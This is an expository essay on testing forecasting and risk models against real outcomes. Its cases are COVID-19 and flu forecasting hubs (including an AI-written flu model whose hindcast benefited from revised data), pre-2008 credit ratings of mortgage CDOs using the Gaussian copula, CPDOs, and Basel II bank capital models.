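*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams did better than the baseline at state level. The share of case counts that fell within the 95% prediction intervals dropped below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues attributed much of this to the lack of an earlier signal in routine health data that could help predict cases, as cases help predict deaths. Testing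 habits and the definition of a case also kept changing.

One team's model, LNQ-ens1, did well, with at least 90% coverage at the county, state and national levels. Its builders adjusted it by hand each week and stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its accuracy during that wave is unknown.

CDC scored the case forecasts as it published them. In November 2020, reported cases fell within the combined forecast's intervals in fewer than half of states and territories, even one week ahead. The agency kept posting case forecasts for another year and stopped in December 2021, after several more failures. In the last set it posted, reported cases in most places fell outside the intervals for every forecast from one to four weeks ahead.

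CDC's withdrawal of the forecasts is still the clearest example in these cases of an agency withdrawing a model because of its record. CDC could judge the forecasts by their record because outcomes arrived within weeks, whereas an agency using the social cost of carbon never gets an outcome to compare with its estimate. Even with a steady supply of evidence, CDC did not act quickly. If it had set a minimum coverage in advance, as *A Case Study in Model Failure?* had recommended for such tests, it might have withdrawn the forecasts before the second winter.

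### Scenarios for reopening and vaccination

A four-week forecast is too short for planning the end of a lockdown. England entered its third lockdown in January 2021, as vaccination was beginning, and the government planned to lift restrictions in four steps. Teams at Warwick, Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine modeled what might happen after each step. They produced six rounds of projections, which went to ministers through the government's scientific advisers. Ministers delayed the last step from June 21 to July 19 as the more contagious Delta variant spread.

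In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, the Warwick modelers report that their projections generally agreed well with the data, and better in later rounds as evidence about the vaccines built up. The projections missed a surge in social mixing during the European football championship in June and July, and the "pingdemic" that followed, when a contact-tracing app told large numbers of people to isolate.

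The modelers evaluated their own projections, and using several scenarios with wide ranges made it easier for the projections to match the data. But they published the projections before each step, so the projections could have proved wrong. England's record is better evidence for this kind of modeling than the Edinburgh group's match between CovidSim and the first wave, which relied on a reproduction number chosen afterwards.

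A second US hub, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, started in December 2020 and made longer-range projections, from three months to two years ahead. A round usually varied two factors, such as vaccine uptake and the arrival of a new variant, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report. Combining two levels of each factor gives four scenarios. Vaccination featured in 11 of the first 16 rounds, and the federal committee that recommends vaccines considered the hub's projections when it discussed vaccinating children and offering boosters.

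The scenario hub pooled its models' probabilities instead of averaging the ends of their ranges. Suppose one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 400 to 500. Averaging the ends gives 250 to 350, which is outside both models' ranges. Pooling the probabilities gives a range of roughly 100 to 500, which shows that the models disagree. Howerton and colleagues found that the pooled projection was consistently more reliable than any single model when the scenarios' assumptions held.

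But the assumptions held for only 22 weeks on average, so most of a two-year projection could rest on assumptions that had already failed. Laboratories usually detected a new variant before it became dominant, so health officials could see when a projection was going out of date and request a new one. CDC still plans with scenarios. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes one in which a variant partly able to evade immunity emerged and one in which it did not.

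### Forecasting programs written by AI

Modeling hubs have continued to operate since the emergency ended. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for setting them up and cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modeling would help them in the next public health emergency.

Recent evaluations give mixed support for combining forecasts. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* (Funk, 2026) found that, in European COVID-19 data, adding models made the combined forecast more accurate and more stable, while selecting only the better models brought no particular advantage. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that a German hub's combined forecast, drawn from up to eight models, was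 among the best but did not consistently beat the individual models. Many of the German models predicted that hospital admissions would start falling in late January, but admissions did not start falling until mid-February.

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranked the combined forecast for influenza in the United States seventh of 39 models in the 2025–26 season. Its prediction intervals missed both the sharp rise in hospital admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January. Google's model ranked first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. An AI system wrote that model's code.

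*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of that system. A language model receives a description of the task and an existing program, and writes a modified program. The system runs the new program on past data and scores it. A search procedure then selects the next program to modify, sometimes the best so far and sometimes one it has hardly explored. People can supply ideas from published research, and the system can combine two methods.

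Aygün and colleagues tested the system on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecast, it chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks, then predicted the weeks that followed. Its average weighted interval score was 26, about 11% better than the hub's combined forecast, which scored 29.

This hindcast was flawed because Google's system used corrected hospital figures, as they stood in May 2025, while the hub's teams had worked from the first, unreliable ones. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the count for a given week can change long after a forecaster has used it.

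Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's files and sorted the results by how much the most recent figure was later revised. The AI-written model beat the combined forecast by 31% where the revision was more than a quarter, but the two were level where it was 1% or less. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total advantage. Bracher and Funk concluded that virtually all of the model's 11% advantage came from the corrected data, though they considered matching the combined forecast impressive in itself.

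Google's researchers had meanwhile entered a revised system in the live hubs for 2025–26, where it had access only to the same data as everyone else. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of its programs matched or beat the hubs' combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. Bracher and Funk confirm that it ranked first for all three. Nicholas Reich, one of Martinson's co-authors, leads the Massachusetts laboratory that helped create the Forecast Hub, but this could hardly have affected forecasts filed before the outcomes were known.

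Bracher and Funk warn that rankings can change a great deal from year to year, so one good season does not guarantee another. The new system's live result does settle the doubt about corrected data, and it took a single winter. Economic figures are also revised long after their first release, and using the revised figures can make a hindcast of economic growth look more accurate than it should. An economist who made this mistake when testing a 30-year projection would have to wait decades to discover it from a live result.

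## Credit ratings for mortgage securities before 2008

A credit rating is also a forecast. It grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to miss a payment, or by how much investors should expect to lose. It can take years to prove a rating wrong. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings, on scales that start at AAA (Moody's writes Aaa). Investors call bonds rated BBB− or better "investment grade" and often call the rest "junk".

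Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage bonds and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a more complicated product. These figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Banks and funds bought the top-rated products partly because regulations treated them as safe. From July 2007, the rating agencies downgraded thousands of them.

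### Pools and tranches

A bank can pool thousands of mortgages and sell bonds that pay investors from the borrowers' repayments. If all the bonds shared losses equally, each would be as risky as the average loan. So the bank divides the bonds into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the next one up loses nothing until the lowest is wiped out.

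*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, to illustrate how a tranche's risk depends on default correlation. A junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior one 19%. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10% of the time, so neither is safer than the bonds.

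In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's example of a typical mortgage pool, 80% of the bonds were rated AAA, 15% were AA or A, and 3% were BBB. Banks found the BBB tranches hard to sell. "So we created the investor," one banker told an industry conference, according to the commission's *The CDO Machine*. Banks bought BBB tranches from many pools and combined them in a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which they also divided into tranches. About three-quarters of a CDO was usually rated AAA.

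### The Gaussian copula

To rate a CDO, an agency needs to know how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. All three agencies' CDO software used versions of a method called the Gaussian copula. A copula is a formula that joins many separate probabilities into one joint distribution, and a Gaussian copula does this with the bell-shaped normal curve. The simplest version works as follows:

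1. Give each borrower a hidden score, X = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × Z. M is a random draw that all borrowers share, and it represents the state of the economy. Z is a separate draw for each borrower, representing personal luck. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly defaults cluster.
2. Assume that a borrower defaults if the score falls below a cutoff, Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the borrower's chance of default. Φ gives the chance that a normal draw falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For p = 10%, the cutoff is −1.28.
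3. Pick a value for M. Borrowers now default independently, each with probability Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1−ρ)). Suppose p is 10% and M is −2, a downturn so bad that only one draw in 44 is worse. The probability is then 20% if ρ is 0.05 and 33% if ρ is 0.20.
4. In a very large pool, personal luck averages out, so this probability is also the share of loans that default. That share exceeds x whenever M is low enough.

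The chance that more than a share x of the loans default is therefore

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

Take a tranche that is safe until a quarter of the loans default, so that x is 25%:

| Chance that each loan defaults (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that more than 25% default |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 30% |

For p = 10% and ρ = 0.05, the calculation is Φ((−1.28 + 0.97 × 0.67) / 0.22) = Φ(−2.79), or about 0.3%. Doubling the default rate makes the tranche nearly 80 times as likely to fail.

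Slight uncertainty about the inputs can greatly increase a tranche's estimated risk. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the default rate is 10% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. With ρ at 0.05, the risk to the tranche is about 2.3%, nearly nine times what it would be if the rate were certain to be 10%. Coval and colleagues recommend including this uncertainty in ratings, and note that far fewer securities would then qualify as AAA.

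### A second layer of pooling

Pooling mortgages reduces risk by averaging out differences in individual borrowers' luck, and the first round of pooling removes most of that risk. In the simple model, a tranche of a very large pool fails whenever M, the factor shared by all the loans in the pool, falls below a fixed level. If every pool depends on the same M, such as the national housing market, similar tranches of different pools all fail at once, so pooling them again removes no risk.

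*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) explains that the rating agencies gave better ratings to pools of subprime mortgages that mixed loans from different regions. Subprime mortgages are loans to people with poor credit. The BBB tranches of these pools were therefore all exposed to the same national market, but the agencies assumed low correlations between them when rating CDOs.

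Banks also used the same tranches repeatedly. They could do this with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out according to how a bond performs without anyone owning it. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime bonds appeared 36,901 times in the CDOs they studied. This turned $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets.

Securities made by pooling tranches from other pools are fragile even when the original pools have nothing in common. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. The middle tranche of each pool, which bore losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment-grade rating. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The new pool's middle tranche earned a AAA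 rating.

When they raised the chance of default to 7.5%, that AAA tranche fell to BBB. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of theirs. (Coval and colleagues give the correlation within each pool as 0.20, but their results match a ρ of about 0.04 in the formula above.) The inputs did not come from a real market, but the simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were independent, which makes the second layer safer.

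### How ratings became policy

US regulators have relied on ratings since 1931, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made banks value publicly traded bonds rated below BBB at a discount. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. It feared that brokers' demand for high ratings would lead agencies to inflate them, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognized. The main requirement for recognition was that users of ratings already considered the agency reliable.

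Under later rules, money market funds could buy rated securities only from the top two short-term rating categories, and from 1989 pension funds could buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher.

In 2001, bank regulators tied the capital that a bank had to hold against mortgage bonds and similar securities to their ratings. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the basic 8% requirement, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA securities, $8 for BBB and $16 for BB. A bank that sold BBB mortgage bonds and bought the AAA tranche of a CDO made from them could cut the capital it needed for that investment by four-fifths. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, notes that the 2001 rule made these top tranches more attractive to large banks.

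No regulator checked the models behind the ratings. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to oversee the rating agencies and required agencies seeking recognition to analyze how their past ratings had performed. But the same law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. Investors had little protection either. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that an investor's reliance on a rating was "not reasonable", although regulators were relying on ratings from the same agencies.

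### What happened to the top-rated tranches

Moody's benchmark for an Aaa rating was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. Cordell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia traced 727 CDOs of a type that came to consist mainly of subprime bonds. They estimated that the senior AAA tranches would lose an average of 55% of their value, or $550,000 per $1 million. They put the losses at 80% for junior AAA tranches and more than 90% for lower-rated tranches.

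They expected investors to lose $420 billion of the $641 billion issued between 1999 and 2007. By March 2011, 71% of those losses had occurred, so the estimate depends only partly on their forecast.

Losses were worst on CDOs issued in 2007, at 84%, but even those from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%. Many of the early CDOs held a mixture of assets, including aircraft leases and mobile home loans, and did badly in the recession of the early 2000s. The industry blamed the variety of assets, rather than concluding that its models understated risk, and moved into subprime mortgages, which had a better record at the time.

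In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar securities, including 14% of those it had first rated Aaa. In an early outside test, the 2008 book chapter *ABS CDO Losses and Valuation* examined 420 CDOs. It predicted defaults in 86% of the senior AAA tranches of CDOs built from the lower-rated subprime bonds of 2006 and 2007.

The mortgage bonds themselves did much better than the CDOs. Material published by the Chicago Fed (2012) cites Moody's estimate that only 4% of AAA subprime bonds from 2005 to 2007 would suffer losses. That is still poor for AAA, since in Fitch's historical data, AAA corporate bonds had a 0.19% chance of default over ten years.

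The second layer of securitization explains most of the gap. Losses in an average subprime pool had to pass 23% before its AAA bonds lost anything. The AAA tranches of CDOs made from BBB bonds had similar protection on paper, about 25%, but those BBB bonds would be worthless once losses on the mortgages reached 8%. The consensus forecast in early 2007 was for losses of 3% to 5%, so losses about twice as high as expected could wipe out the whole CDO.

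### What the agencies knew about their data

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that from 2004 to 2007 Moody's and S&P used models with inadequate data for predicting how subprime and other high-risk mortgages would perform. By 2006 both agencies knew that their ratings were inaccurate, and they revised their models. But they did not use the new models to re-rate existing securities, which delayed thousands of downgrades.

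From about 1996, Moody's rated subprime pools with a formula that estimated average losses from factors such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The formula used a standard curve for how far losses might spread around that average. For safer mortgages, Moody's introduced a model in 2003 that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose about 4% a year on average. Moody's began using a version for subprime loans in late 2006, when most of the lending was over.

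On a conference call in March 2007, an investment firm asked what would happen to Fitch's ratings if house prices stayed flat for a long time. Fitch replied that its model would start to break down. It said that if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told senators that the company had warned about falling lending standards and had steadily raised its loss expectations between 2003 and 2006, so that newer bonds had more protection. The performance of the AAA mortgage bonds partly supports this defense, but the defense does not explain the ratings on CDOs.

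### Four explanations

Users of the Gaussian copula chose the low correlations between BBB tranches, but many people blamed the formula itself. The worked example shows that the formula gives alarming answers when the inputs are alarming, and Moody's did not use it for the mortgage pools. The formula does have a known weakness, in that it makes extreme joint defaults very unlikely unless the correlation is high.

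In 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers tested new subprime bonds against different paths for house prices. They found that the protection for BBB bonds was suited to prices rising by between 5% and 8% a year for the life of the bond, so the bonds could be in trouble even if prices did not fall. The rating agencies could have run the same test, because it relied on stated assumptions and needed no data on future defaults.

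Ratings also affected the house prices that the models took as given. Coval and colleagues argue that demand for AAA securities lowered the cost of borrowing and fed the housing boom. While prices rose, borrowers in difficulty could sell or refinance, so few defaulted. The agencies were therefore partly judging their models on data that their ratings had helped to create, and that understated the risk.

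A third explanation is that banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of a 2017 settlement with Moody's, describes how business concerns affected one standard. In 2004 a Moody's committee discussed its Aaa target for CDOs, and the minutes called the target's strictness "a serious business issue". The committee let analysts use a looser target, halfway in a sense between Aaa and the next rating down, and did not announce the change publicly.

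The committee also had a technical reason for the change, since the Aaa target was much stricter than past corporate defaults seemed to justify. When Moody's removed the change from its software in 2010, top ratings became only about half a notch stricter, which is too little to account for losses of 55%. The mortgage ratings may have had a bigger problem. A manager wrote in October 2007 that an initial analysis had found them "4 notches off".

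Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between AAA tranches rated by the main combinations of agencies. This does not rule out bias from the fee system, because issuers paid all three agencies. But the researchers also found that the worst CDOs tended to come from banks such as Citigroup and UBS, which took heavy losses on the top tranches of such deals. Bankers who knew the ratings were false would probably not have kept so many of those tranches.

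Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested a fourth explanation, that analysts went beyond what their model supported. They obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three agencies and ran their own simple Gaussian copula simulation to estimate how much of each CDO should be AAA. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, so the model was fairly ordinary. But the agency model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ratings the agency gave.

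On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The agency added the most to CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA shares. In the lowest fifth, the model implied an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%. Griffin and Tang could not explain the additions by the manager's experience or by extra protections such as insurance, and CDOs with larger additions were later downgraded more. They also found that over 90% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA.

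This is good evidence that judgment made the ratings worse, at least at one agency. But following the model would not have prevented the disaster. The average 2007 CDO in Cordell and colleagues' data lost 84% of its value, leaving 16% for investors. Even if only 42.6% of such a CDO had been rated AAA, that tranche would have lost more than three-fifths of its value. The house-price assumptions and the second layer of pooling caused most of the damage, and the looser standards added to it.

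### A test without mortgages

The agencies made a similar mistake with the CPDO, a fund-like security that first appeared in 2006 and had no subprime loans or tranches. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, a Federal Reserve paper by Gordy and Willemann (2010), examines these securities. S&P rated the first one AAA, although it paid investors two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to each other.

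A CPDO sold insurance against default on the bonds of a group of investment-grade companies, backed by investors' cash. It could insure up to 15 times as much debt as it held in cash. When the price of this insurance, called the spread, rose, the insurance it had already sold at the old price lost value. Under the CPDO's rules, the manager then had to take on more risk, up to the limit, in the hope that spreads would fall back and make up the loss.

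The rating depended on how high spreads might go. S&P's model for the spread S was

d(log S) = κ(θ − log S) dt + σ dW

The first term pulls the spread toward a normal level, θ, and the second adds random shocks. S&P set κ at 0.4, which closes about a third of the gap to θ each year, and σ at 0.25, which makes the shocks about 25% a year.

On March 20, 2007, the average spread was 31.6 basis points, or 0.316% a year. Gordy and Willemann simulated the following year 10 million times with S&P's model, and the spread never exceeded 102 basis points. The actual spread reached 144.5 within 11 months, about seven standard deviations above what the model predicted for that date.

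Even in the calm period from June 2004 to June 2007, the variance of daily changes in spreads was nearly twice what S&P's model assumed, and very large changes were far more common than the model implied. S&P could have run much the same test before most CPDOs came to market. S&P could fairly argue that nobody should judge a model by the worst financial crisis in decades, but spreads in late 2007 were roughly similar to those of 2002.

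Moody's used a more elaborate model that did no better. The *Financial Times* reported in 2008 that Moody's had found a coding error in early 2007, and that correcting it would have lowered some ratings by up to four notches. Moody's fixed the error but made other changes that offset the effect. Gordy and Willemann reversed the changes Moody's might have made, and the model still assigned almost no probability to what happened. Verifying the code would have caught the error, but only comparing the model with real spreads could have shown that it was wrong.

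The first CPDO default came in November 2007, eight months after Moody's rated the notes Aaa. That rating implied a chance of default of less than 1 in 250,000 within a year. In April 2007, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, had already published critical reports on CPDOs they had not been paid to rate. DBRS concluded that a BBB rating was as easy to justify as AAA, and Fitch concluded that the first CPDOs did not even deserve AA.

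### What changed in the law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other measures of credit risk. US banks now calculate the capital they must hold against a tranche using a formula based on the share of loans in arrears and the tranche's place in the order of losses.

Congress also tried to make rating agencies liable for ratings that issuers quoted in official sale documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and sales of new asset-backed bonds briefly stalled. The SEC then said it would not enforce its rule requiring issuers to disclose ratings, so the new liability had little effect.

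Dodd-Frank's ban on using credit ratings in regulations applies only to federal agencies, while state regulators supervise American insurers. In 2009, the states stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for most mortgage bonds and hired outside firms to model the losses instead. For most other bonds, capital requirements still depend on ratings in 2026. Many of these ratings are private, meaning only the investors and regulators can see them, and cover loans that rarely trade. Since January 2026, analysts at the state regulators' national association have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable.

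The European Union relies on credit ratings more openly than the United States does. Its updated bank capital rules, which took effect in January 2025, still let banks use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against many loans and securities. In both the United States and Europe, issuers still pay for most ratings.

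## Bank capital rules that rely on banks' own models

Since 2007 many large banks have used their own risk estimates, rather than ratings from outside agencies, to calculate how much capital they need. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards member countries write into their own laws, agreed on this approach in 2004 as part of a package called Basel II. A bank with lower risk estimates can lend more with the same capital, so it has a reason to prefer models that make its borrowers look safe.

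The Basel Committee's first rules, from 1988, sorted loans into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, whether the company was sound or shaky. Shaky companies paid more interest, so the rules encouraged risky lending. Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default in the next year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula in the rules then turns these estimates into required capital.

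### The capital formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation. For a home mortgage it is

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × 3.09) / √(1−ρ)) − p]

K is capital as a share of the loan, p is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. As in the rating agencies' copula, ρ sets how strongly defaults cluster. The 3.09 comes from the 99.9% standard and represents a downturn so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The Φ term gives the share of borrowers who default in such a downturn. The formula subtracts p because banks should cover ordinary losses from income and reserves. For loans to companies, a further factor raises the capital for longer loans.

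The committee set ρ at 0.15 for all home mortgages. Suppose a bank puts the probability of default at 1% and expects to lose 20% of the loan if the borrower defaults. The part inside Φ is (−2.33 + 0.39 × 3.09) / 0.92, or about −1.23, so 11% of borrowers default in the terrible year. Capital is 0.20 × (11% − 1%) = 2.0% of the loan.

If the bank's estimate is 0.5% instead, 6.7% of borrowers default in the terrible year and the required capital is about 1.25% of the loans. Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by 38%, or about $760 million on $100 billion of mortgages.

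Banks can't change ρ, but their own models influenced its value. The committee "reverse engineered" ρ for consumer loans and mortgages by looking for values that made its formula roughly match supervisors' records of past losses and the capital figures from large banks' models.

### Why nobody can check a one-in-a-thousand-year standard

The 99.9% standard means that a bank's losses should exceed its capital in one year out of a thousand, on average. If a bank meets the standard, there is a 97% chance that 30 years of its records contain no such year. If the true risk is ten times what the bank's model estimates, that chance is still 74%. A supervisor would need about 300 years of records to have a 95% chance of detecting even one such year at that higher risk.

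Looking at more banks helps less than it seems to. The formula assumes that each bank has so many small loans that its losses depend only on the state of the economy. If that is true, similar banks all run out of capital in the same year, and 50 banks over 30 years provide about as much evidence as one bank over the same period.

A supervisor can test the default probabilities more easily, but data from calm years understate them. If the true probability is 1% and ρ is 0.15, the formula implies that in half of all years fewer than 0.6% of borrowers default, because a few very bad years pull up the average. A bank with data from a quiet decade could honestly estimate 0.6% and hold about 30% less capital than it should.

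The Basel Committee set the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, and it does provide some protection. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%, and the rest of the formula is right, it would run short of capital in about one year in 140, rather than one in 1,000. But that calculation depends on the same bell curve, which nobody can check at its extremes.

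### What happened at German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's introduction of Basel II to compare default estimates that affected banks' capital with estimates that did not. The data come from the German central bank's register of business loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks covered, 45 large ones adopted the internal ratings-based approach. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so these banks moved their loans over in stages. During the change, a bank estimated default probabilities for all its borrowers, but only some of the estimates affected its capital.

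These are the averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks slightly overestimated defaults when the estimate did not matter for capital, and underestimated them by about a third when it did.

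The two groups of loans could have gone to different kinds of firms, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. A firm's lenders are all estimating the same thing, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on the others. Yet the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when a bank's capital requirement depended on them.

The underestimates were worst for the borrowers who looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the probability of default at 0.06% on average, but 0.53% defaulted. The rules required €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have required €6.10 if banks had used the actual default rate. Across all the loans, the same correction would have added €34.7 billion to required capital, an increase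 of 76%.

Five years is a short period for testing default probabilities, and this one included a recession, when defaults usually exceed estimates. But the recession can't explain the whole gap, because the estimates were too low in every year and the same banks' other estimates were not.

A more innocent explanation is what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several banks honestly estimate a firm's risk, some too high and some too low. The bank with the most optimistic estimate offers the cheapest loan and wins the business. Its model could be right on average across all applicants and still be too optimistic about the loans it made. Two findings support this explanation. The underestimates were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, and estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new system.

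Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans with lower risk estimates, even to the same firm in the same year, although a bank that believed a borrower was safer should have charged less. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks probably knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They suggest that banks had less reason to record bad news about a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once doing so would raise their capital requirements, but they don't accuse the banks of fraud.

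The banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. They favored firms with low estimated risk, as the reform intended, but these were also the firms whose risk they underestimated most. Behn and colleagues do not judge whether the extra lending was worth the danger.

Supervisors missed errors this large partly because they examined one model at a time, and a single model might cover few loans. A bank with 200 loans at a stated default probability of 0.06% should expect about one default every eight years. At the actual rate of 0.53%, it would have about one a year, and two or three defaults could look like bad luck. The researchers, by contrast, had almost 60,000 annual loan records in that group. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates.

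### Different answers for the same borrowers

The Basel Committee ran a more direct comparison, asking 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. In the results, published in 2013, the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points, though the effect was less than one point at 22 of the 32 banks. The committee has since published a second analysis of why risk weights vary between banks, which is listed in PwC's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*.

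These exercises show that some of the banks must have been wrong, but not which ones. Large companies and governments default so rarely that the bank furthest from the others could have had the best model. The agreement about ranking fits the German evidence, where the approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which firms would default. A bank can use a model like that to decide whom to lend to, but required capital depends on the level of the estimates, which the German banks got wrong.

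### The US guidance of 2011

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. It told banks how to manage the risk of relying on faulty or misused models. It defines validation as checking that a model does what it was designed to do and suits the bank's use of it.

Validating a model includes reviewing its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its output with outcomes. Checking its fit on data held back during development is no substitute for a backtest. For models that predict far ahead, banks should also look at early results, but these do not replace the full test.

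The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find a model's faults, enough authority to get it changed, and no stake in whether it passes. The supervisors explain that a model's users seldom question a result that benefits them. The German banks, for example, benefited from their low estimates.

In another passage, the Federal Reserve and OCC warn that choosing an extreme point on a model's distribution may not be cautious if the distribution itself is wrong. The passage does not name the Basel formula, but it applies to it because the formula's 99.9% standard is such a point.

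The guidance is sensible, but the German case suggests that requiring validation is not enough. German banks already had to validate their approved models every year and adjust any whose estimates did not match actual defaults, but the underestimates lasted throughout the five years that Behn and colleagues studied.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but drops the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year, and lets the timing vary. The Federal Reserve says it will not criticize a bank for not following the guidance, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

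Supervisors elsewhere have been checking banks' models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. The Bank of England's model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, also call for independent validation.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee finished revising its rules in December 2017 with the last part of the Basel III package. It still let banks use internal models for many loans but set minimum values for some of the estimates. It also added an output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard risk weights, and the total it uses to set its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure.

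The Basel Committee (2003) had already proposed a temporary floor in a draft of Basel II, under which capital calculated with the models should not fall below 90% of the old requirement in the first year and 80% in the second.

The mortgage example shows how the permanent floor works. At a default probability of 1%, the formula's 2.0% of capital corresponds to a risk weight of 25%. At 0.5%, the risk weight is about 16%. If the standard risk weight for these mortgages is 30% and the bank owns nothing else, the floor is 0.725 × 30%, or about 22%, which means capital of 1.74%. With the floor, halving the estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the bank's required capital by 13% instead of 38%.

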